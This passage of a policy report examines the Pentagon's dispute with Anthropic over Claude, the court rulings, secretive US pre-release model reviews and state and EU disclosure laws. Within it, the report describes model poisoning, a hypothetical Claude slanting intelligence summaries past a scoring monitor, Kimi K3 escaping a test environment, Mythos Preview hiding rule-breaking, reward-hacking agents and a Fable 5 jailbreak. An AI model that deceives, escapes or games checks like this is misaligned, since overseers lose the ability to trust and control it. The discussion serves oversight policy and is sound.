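| Gradual change ("drift") | A deployed model is static and cannot change on its own | Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data |
| New versions | Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before approval | Anthropic could secretly alter the replacement beforehand |
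| Enforcing the usage policy | It is only a contract, with no technical means of enforcement | The restrictions would give Anthropic an "operational veto" |

*From the filings and sworn statements that Judge Lin describes in her August ruling.*

The Pentagon's position changed within a week. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude or alter it before or during an operation. By 24 March he was discussing only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". Michael, whose memo set out the case for the designation, had therefore misunderstood a basic fact about a system his department had used for a year, or had at least described it wrongly under oath.

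The Pentagon's remaining argument is sounder. Through training, Anthropic decides what each new Claude model will refuse and how it weighs competing goals, and nobody can identify those decisions by inspecting the model's weights. A developer could in principle train a model to pass ordinary tests but fail at a task the developer disapproved of. Government lawyers called this risk "model poisoning".

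Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to hide anything malicious in a model update or planned to. The Pentagon tests each model and decides when to install a new one. It had also begun an audit for malicious changes but did not claim to have found any. Lin added that many other software suppliers could try to hide something in an update, so the danger was not unique to Anthropic.

The government offered nothing to show that its tests would miss a hidden change, so the judge could accept Anthropic's evidence that they were good enough. That doesn't establish how much the tests would catch. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 responses, a test of 3,000 prompts has about a 74% chance of missing it, and the chance is higher if the behaviour appears only in situations the testers didn't think of. The same is true of unintended faults.

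### Why both accounts can be true

Anthropic's testimony is about Claude after handover, while the Pentagon's surviving argument concerns the training before it. A developer can have almost complete influence over a model's behaviour until it delivers the weights, but it then has none unless the customer accepts a new version.

Suppose Claude began leaving inconvenient evidence out of intelligence summaries on a classified network. Anthropic would not see the summaries. The monitoring tool scores prompts, and an ordinary request for a summary would probably score low even if the answer was misleading. Judge Lin did not mention in the ruling whether anyone at the Pentagon reads the scores. An analyst who checked a summary against the original documents would be the most likely person to notice the omissions.

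If the analyst reported the problem, the Pentagon would have to decide what to do, because Anthropic couldn't pause the model or restrict its tools. The Pentagon can act quickly if it recognises the danger, but its staff did not train Claude and may find it hard to tell a misaligned model from one that is simply bad at summarising. Anthropic could help only if someone gave its cleared employees enough detail, and the record shows no requirement for the Pentagon to do that.

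Repair would take longest because Anthropic would need to reproduce the fault, possibly without the classified documents that triggered it, and then get the replacement model approved. The Pentagon fears Anthropic's power to change Claude's behavior through training, but training is also the only way to remove a fault from the model itself. Strict approval of new versions protects the military from a dishonest supplier but leaves a known fault in place for longer. In the meantime, the Pentagon could add outside checks or withdraw the model from sensitive work.

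### How hosting changes what a developer can do

Claude Gov shows that running a model in the cloud doesn't by itself give its developer access. It matters more who runs the safeguards and who may read the logs.

| | Copy installed on an agency's or contractor's hardware | Government cloud region where the developer has no access | Cloud service where the developer runs the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
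| Example | None in the court record | Claude Gov | Commercial Claude; OpenAI's planned Pentagon service |
| Who can see prompts | The agency and any contractor it allows | The agency and any contractor it allows | Also the developer, within the limits of contracts and clearances |
| What can block a harmful request | The model's own refusals and any controls the agency adds | The same; Claude Gov's monitoring tool cannot intervene | Also the developer's classifiers |
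| Who can stop the model | The agency | The agency, or the cloud provider on its instructions | Also the developer, unless the contract forbids it |
| How a fault gets fixed | The agency installs a replacement | The provider installs a replacement after approval | The developer can adjust classifiers first, but a new model may still need approval |

*The Claude Gov entries rest largely on sworn evidence. The entries for installed copies, and several of those for developer-run services, are inferences from how such systems work.*

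An installed copy is the hardest to oversee from outside. It can run with no outside connection, and the agency may keep using an old version long after the developer has fixed a fault in newer ones. A government cloud region makes it easier to replace the model in one place. The provider can also keep central logs, though the logs help with misalignment only if someone who understands the model reads them.

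The developer-run service offers the best chance of catching a fault early, but it also gives the developer some of the power that Michael wrongly attributed to Anthropic. If a classifier misclassified an urgent military request, it could block the request during an operation, and the Pentagon would be right to want a way to bypass the classifier.

A compromise could let the developer watch but not interfere. Claude Gov's monitoring tool already records scores without being able to block anything. The Pentagon could let a few cleared Anthropic employees see those scores and a sample of the model's answers. This would require permission and more clearances but little new technology.

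### Why the two courts disagreed

The cases involved the same company, the same refusal and much of the same evidence, but the laws differ in wording and the judges saw the facts differently.

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, No. 26-1049, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
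| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Much the same to information technology, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic got no proper notice or hearing beforehand | Anthropic got prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
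| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Lin read the statute in her case as aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code. She wrote that a company that openly insists on contract terms is doing something quite different and doesn't become an adversary by being stubborn. She also doubted that the security concern was genuine. Michael wrote his four-page memo one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, and on 4 March he emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. The government had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat but was later discussing the use of Mythos with the company.

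The procedure was faulty too. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Hegseth was required to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but Judge Lin found no sign that he had done either. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

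The judge set aside the designation and blocked both that ban and Trump's order to federal agencies. She rejected Anthropic's separate argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. This and the disagreement over the overseas operation gave the Pentagon reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

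This reasoning avoids the mistake in Michael's first statement, because a model can refuse a task without anyone at Anthropic accessing it. At the hearing in May, Katsas had already moved on from the idea of a remote off switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that he told Anthropic's lawyer it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the one the Pentagon would need three months later. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

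The majority was right that restrictions set in training can affect military work, but its evidence that they had done so is weaker than it sounds. The only refusals Judge Lin discussed were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial Claude. Those refusals are little evidence of how Claude Gov behaves, because Anthropic built it to refuse less. If the danger is that a model is opaque and unpredictable, it applies to every supplier. The government conceded in San Francisco that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model.

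Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had said that she could see no evidence of malice in Anthropic's conduct and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Her dissent concerned the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which she evidently thought Anthropic did not meet. (The Clearinghouse summary has her arguing that it did, but that was the majority's view.)

The disagreement is over how broadly to read the word "manipulate". On a broad reading, a developer manipulates a product's function whenever it trains a model to refuse something the customer wants. On a narrow reading, the word takes its meaning from "sabotage" and "maliciously" earlier in the sentence and covers only hostile interference. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's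 own words describe a different kind of threat. The narrow reading seems better for ordinary safety training, which developers do openly and for all their customers. The phrase "any person" gives the broad reading some support, since Congress did not limit this law to adversaries.

### Appeals since the rulings

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, but they show that the full court is willing to overrule its panels in disputes of this kind.

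The government was expected to challenge the August ruling in San Francisco, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). It had already appealed the March injunction, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit decided the related case.

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts and from subcontracts for its work, while Judge Lin's ruling protects the company's other government and commercial business. That protection may be incomplete, because the heads of other agencies can also use the law that the D.C. Circuit interpreted, so another department could make its own finding against Anthropic or a different developer.

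### What the rulings reward

The cost of keeping a safety condition depends heavily on which ruling lasts. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from military contractors and related clients by 50% to 100% and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction already protected the company by then, but the Washington designation was in force throughout. Anthropic could apparently survive that designation, though a smaller developer that depended on military sales might not.

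Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company can campaign for AI regulation but risks exclusion if it refuses a contract term the Pentagon considers essential. A developer that wants classified work therefore has good reason to write its limits as promises to follow existing law, as OpenAI largely did. OpenAI and others had accepted the Pentagon's terms months before the ruling, so the ruling didn't cause that choice, but it makes it harder for the next company to refuse those terms.

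The majority also counted restrictions inside the model, and past refusals, as evidence of risk. That gives developers a reason to train government versions to refuse less, even where a refusal would prevent a serious mistake. But the pressure is limited, because the court upheld the Pentagon's decision as reasonable without requiring it to reject models with safeguards, and the military has no use for a model that behaves recklessly. A developer could also address the worry about sudden refusals by testing for them with the Pentagon in advance and agreeing on what the model will decline.

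The case could also discourage developers from monitoring their models. Anthropic's strongest defence in San Francisco was that it could neither observe nor interfere with Claude after handover. A developer that could watch the model in real time and stop it would be better placed to deal with misalignment, but easier to accuse of wanting a veto. The treatment of the Venezuela question adds to this problem. If asking a contractor about an operation can count against a company, its staff may decide not to ask, and on a network where they can't read the logs, they may then learn nothing about the operation.

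In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government in Washington, defends the Pentagon's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders can't be sure what it will allow. This is a good reason to choose another supplier but a weaker one for labelling the first a security risk, especially when it has offered to help with the switch, as Amodei had.

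Congress could separate those two responses. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence appropriation bill under discussion in July would forbid the government to designate a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. Under such a rule, the Pentagon could still stop doing business with a developer that insisted on a safety condition, but it could not bar the developer from subcontracting on other companies' Pentagon contracts for that reason alone.

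## What happened when the US government reviewed models before release

The Pentagon tests Claude as a customer, to see whether it suits its work. Other parts of the US government also examine models before release, and they come closer to an outside check. They can ask for a model without its safeguards and test it using classified knowledge of hacking and weapons. But these reviews only help outsiders if the testers look for the right dangers and answer to someone other than the officials who want to use the model.

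### The Commerce Department's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has done much of this testing. It is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Center can't require companies to submit models, so it relies on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, and the Center renegotiated the first two agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

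By then the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so the results describe a worst case, not the version that partners receive. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

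The best public evidence that these tests improve models comes from NIST (2025), which reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made specific security improvements after the Center and the UK AI Security Institute found problems in their systems. The two companies described the improvements on their own blogs, so they decided how much to reveal. For most of the 40 evaluations, outsiders can't tell whether the Center found anything serious or whether the developer changed the model as a result.

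### What the Center publishes and who directs it

The Center has since become less open. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the Center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the president's new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeated the report. A letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the White House to let the Center publish where possible. A month before the Journal's report, the Commerce Department had removed without explanation a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

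The Center still published some assessments during the pause. One covered GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. In July the Center and the UK institute published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited that assessment in a letter to the commerce secretary. A hospital choosing software could therefore read the US government's view of Kimi K3's cyber risks but apparently not its view of Mythos 5's. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the Center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader.

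The agency had already lost two leaders that year. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer attributes the decision partly to hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). NIST's director then took charge temporarily.

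The White House has also become more involved. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the Center would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the Center. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), from the same Associated Press story, reported that the Center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

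A White House official cited coordination problems as a reason for the October plan, and testing does involve many agencies. But the White House also promotes AI use across government and has been in a long dispute with Anthropic. Testers who report to the White House may find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses the administration or delays a model it wants.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

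President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a review process. They had to consult the Commerce Department, but the order did not put the department's Center in charge.

The process starts with a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at cyber operations. The agencies set a threshold, and the NSA's director decides which models pass it and so count as "covered frontier models". The director consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others, but makes the final decision. A developer can ask about a model while still building it. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

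The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". It also works with the government to choose those partners, to help protect critical infrastructure. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. That would spread access more widely than Project Glasswing did at first.

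The 30 days come before partner access, not before public release. A developer could give a model to the government for a month and then to partners for much longer, because section 3 doesn't limit how long the partner stage lasts. It also doesn't specify what happens if testers find a danger on day 29. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence or pre-approval.

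Section 3 was written for wider releases and fits some restricted deployments badly. A developer that built a model only for an intelligence agency might never plan to release it to other partners, so there would be no release date from which to count back the 30 days. The order also does not specify whether a government version with fewer refusals needs a new review after the public version has been reviewed. The unpublished framework for carrying out the order may resolve these questions.

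### The June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration used a different power, export controls. It sent Anthropic a directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had launched three days earlier. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply at once, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

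The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. According to the company, the jailbreak mostly consisted of asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration, the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders have little to check its account against because the government gave the company its evidence only verbally.

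Before the launch, the US government had also spent weeks trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, alongside the UK institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff. In thousands of hours of combined testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities. Either this testing missed a serious problem that was discovered later, or the problem was as minor as Anthropic believed and the government forced the model off the market anyway.

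A jailbreak also doesn't explain the ban on Mythos 5 very well, because the model's vetted users already work with some safeguards lifted and have less need for a jailbreak. Officials may have worried more generally about foreigners getting strong cyber tools. Defenders lost access to the model along with everyone else.

Access returned in stages. By 27 June, Anthropic had permission to restore Mythos 5 for selected organisations. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, puts the shutdown at nineteen days, which means it ended around 1 July. Anthropic was negotiating with the government over safeguards in late June, but it is unclear what, if anything, the company changed or why officials lifted the controls.

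### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month and had planned to release it to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead started by giving about 20 companies access that day. Officials had approved each company, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI shared customers' names and the government gave feedback.

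OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that officials would have to approve each customer. It said it did not want this process, which kept the best tools from defenders and other users, to become the "long-term default". But it also said that cooperating was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, as below the Critical threshold for cyber capability in its safety framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. OpenAI had used 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attempts to break its safeguards, and people were to run similar tests for another two weeks before the wider launch.

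The Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
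|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals | Asked OpenAI to limit the first release |
| Legal power used | Export controls | None announced |
| Dates of the restriction | 12 June to about 1 July | 26 June to 9 July |
| Who had access at first | No customers | About 20 approved companies |
| How it ended | Selected organisations regained Mythos 5 first, then the government lifted the controls | General release after further testing |

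The GPT-5.6 preview was closer to a useful review. The testers had time with the model, OpenAI's experts were available, and the delay was short. But no government report on the results appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the Center found a fault, confirmed OpenAI's conclusions or ran out of time.

### A framework that only participants have seen

Both cases took place before the administration had written the rules the order called for. On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went over the framework with companies at a staff-level meeting. According to three sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House did not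 plan to publish it and would give the details only to participating companies.

The order classifies the cyber benchmark but not the framework. The official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Some secrecy is sensible, since a published benchmark would help developers train models to score just below the threshold. It is less clear why the rules on how long a review lasts and who can be a trusted partner need the same protection.

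*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would leave out cheaper open models, which anyone can download and run. Outside researchers can test an open model themselves, so they depend less on a government review. But a developer can't recall an open model after release, so finding dangers beforehand matters more.

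In September more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for the framework's release, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). In their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. CBS News found the framework still unreleased on 10 September. In October two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

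Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. No release appears to have been reported since, so it was probably still secret in early December.

### Hidden licensing or a voluntary review

Critics say the administration has created a licensing system without admitting it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it "effectively a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, described an "informal" one without consistent rules. Conner makes this case at greatest length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. He argues that the June directive worked as a threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI's cooperation two weeks later was voluntary in name only.

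When Axios reported that OpenAI had a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the order's ban on mandatory licensing and said that all testing and meetings were voluntary.

Both sides are partly right. The White House is correct about the order, and nobody has identified a law that OpenAI would have broken by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But the order doesn't limit the government's other powers, and officials had just moved quickly to use one of them against Anthropic. OpenAI also said the government supported its plan for a wider release as long as the extra testing raised no concerns. A company told this will reasonably treat the government's answer as permission. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI gave in because of the directive,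 though the timing makes it likely that the company had it in mind.

Conner's most pointed objection is that secrecy would allow favouritism. The administration could name one political party's national committee as a trusted partner and leave out the other, or hold back one company's model while letting a rival release a similar one. Neither is known to have happened, but without published criteria, favouritism would be hard to prove. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also objected to the hidden criteria and unnamed partners. In August, a group of senators criticised "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" in a letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026).

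Few of these critics oppose government review altogether. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that security checks before release are reasonable, and Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair, transparent process set out in law. They mainly want to know the rules. De Mooy points out that export controls have long used public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. She suggests a similar public threshold for AI and a firm deadline, after which a developer may release the model unless the government cites a legal power to stop it.

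A review that can delay a release has one safety advantage over the Center's earlier testing, because it gives developers a strong reason to fix whatever the testers find. But the government can also use that pressure for purposes other than safety, and outsiders cannot tell when it does.

### Whether a cyber review looks for misalignment

The order's benchmark measures what a model can do, not whether it stays within its permissions. A model that is mediocre at hacking could still slant an intelligence summary or hide its mistakes, and the NSA would have no reason to designate it. Two models with the same benchmark score could behave very differently with access to an agency's files.

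There is still a case for starting with cyber skill, because a misaligned model that is good at hacking can reach more systems and is harder to stop. A cyber threshold therefore catches some of the models whose misalignment would matter most. Cyber tests can also expose bad behaviour by accident, as the UK institute's test of Mythos 5 did. The testers had to examine what the model did during the test, since the score alone would not have revealed the behaviour. It is not public whether American testers do the same on the classified benchmark.

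The Center's remit is wider than the order's, but it too concentrates on misuse. Its page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" it will focus on. The Center also plans to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but only in systems from adversary countries. Staff have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which is close to misalignment, though their concern is accurate measurement.

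Kimi K3 shows how the two kinds of test can differ. The joint assessment in July found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks when testers asked. In August, a researcher reported that the model had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet during a separate evaluation. Restricted customers need to know both whether a model will obey dangerous requests and whether it will exceed its permissions.

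A later agreement, signed at the end of September, does mention alignment. In the White House "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls to monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment", outside evaluations, and a board-level committee to review progress, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. The companies would do the monitoring themselves, so unless the outside evaluations cover models on classified networks, the commitment adds little to what Anthropic could already do before handing over Claude Gov.

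De Mooy also notes that much of the risk comes from several agents working together, with shared memory and access to tools, while the government reviews one model at a time. After its review, a model can gain new abilities through cheap further training. Both problems are especially serious for custom government versions.

### Independent assessors and published partner criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes that would keep the order's structure. Its premise is that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so no outside expert is in a position to catch an error.

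The first change would bring in federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE, Carnegie Mellon University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They already have secure facilities and staff who know both AI and cybersecurity. Because their outside work is limited, they don't depend on money from developers. The centres would act as third-party assessors, and cleared government officials would still make the final decision, much as they do when approving cloud services for federal use.

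This would help with mistakes in the benchmark, and the extra time and cost seem manageable because the centres already have Pentagon contracts. Those contracts also limit their independence. The NSA is part of the Pentagon and was reportedly using Mythos Preview in April, so the assessors would work for the same department as a likely user of the models. The assessors could be frank with officials in private, but the public would still have to trust that officials listened. To look for misalignment, the assessors would also need a broader assignment than checking cyber tests.

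The second change is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. De Mooy counts about 100 organisations that had access by August under unpublished criteria. With public criteria, a regional hospital network could find out whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could check whether officials had applied the rules consistently. The criteria could also require partners to keep logs and report serious failures, which would make early access more useful for finding faults. The criteria need not reveal anything about the classified benchmark.

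## How far laws, Congress and outside researchers can see in

The officials who review models before release work for the same government that wants to use them. Anyone else who wants to check a restricted model needs a law that requires disclosure, the power to demand documents, or an invitation from the developer. Each of these lets outsiders learn more about models that partners or businesses use than about models on classified networks.

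### California's law covers partners as well as the public

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy from an online archive of AI laws, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, not necessarily the public, to use, modify, copy or combine with other software.

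Under California's law, giving Mythos Preview to fifty companies to use was a deployment, assuming the model passed the law's computing threshold. Anthropic's own policy leaves open whether such a release counts. The law requires a large developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

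Giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it. This exempts safety testers, but whether it covers early partners is open to argument. For example, some Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview before its system card came out. Anthropic arguably owed a report when they started if they were mainly searching their own software for flaws, but it didn't if they were mainly trying the model out for Anthropic. Only California's attorney general can bring a case, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

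Companies that use a public model under an enterprise contract can read the same report as everyone else. A version with fewer refusals needs a new report only if the developer has "substantially modified" the model. The act leaves it to each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

For models that only its staff use, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The act exempts these summaries from the state's public records law, so the office may know about a model that nobody else outside the company has heard of.

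Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", but three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. Legislators narrowed some of these categories while debating the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The fourth kind is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes tried to hide that they had broken a rule, but Anthropic could reasonably have decided that this didn't qualify as a critical safety incident.

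### What the California act leaves out for federal work

Handing a model to a federal agency is also a deployment under the California definition, but other parts of the act limit what the developer has to disclose. The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer doesn't have to assess what the military might do with its model in a lawful operation. It might still have to assess whether the model could escape its user's control, since the government would not have chosen that.

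Developers may redact their reports to protect national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the security concern allows, and keep the original for five years. The act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A secrecy clause in OpenAI's Pentagon contract could therefore override a duty to publish. Read literally, this exception would not help a developer whose model reaches an agency only through a contractor such as Palantir, because the developer has no contract with the agency.

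Even without these exemptions, a developer could report only the incidents it knows about. The deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it, and Anthropic can't see what Claude does on the Pentagon's networks.

State officials can also use their general investigative powers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had found evidence that its training may have rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when their proper tools failed. A subpoena could require OpenAI to hand over the records behind that finding, even though the attack began in internal testing.

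### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment brought the law closer to California's and that the law now defines large developers by revenue. The two states' laws probably treat federal work similarly.

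The New York law does not cover companies that only host other developers' models or build products on them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so Amazon and Palantir would take on no duties for helping to supply Claude to the government. Incident reporting should be faster than in California. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

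The European Union's AI Act ties most duties for general-purpose models to "placing on the market", which is the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. A private contract with one European bank should count. Research and testing before that point fall outside the act, and so does purely internal use that isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. It is less clear whether a preview for a few cybersecurity partners counts as commercial supply or as testing.

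| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for general-purpose models, with fines from August 2026 |
| Computing used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties |
| What triggers a report on a model | Making it available to a third party | Deployment | Placing it on the EU market |
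| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm |

*The New York deadline comes from the act as signed in December 2025.*

Developers of models above the EU's computing threshold must evaluate the models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold, so regulators can know about a model before any customer has it.

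The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, adds detail to these duties. Developers that sign it give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and normally bring in independent evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. Most of the information goes to regulators, and signatories have to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

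The AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a system also has civilian uses, those remain covered. The act distinguishes AI systems from the models inside them, and the exclusion mentions only systems, so it is not entirely clear whether a model built only for an intelligence agency is excluded. European regulators seem unlikely to try to regulate such a model, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state. When an army uses a commercial model, the developer still has to test the commercial version, but the AI Office has no authority over how the army uses it.

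### Federal rules and the exemption for national security

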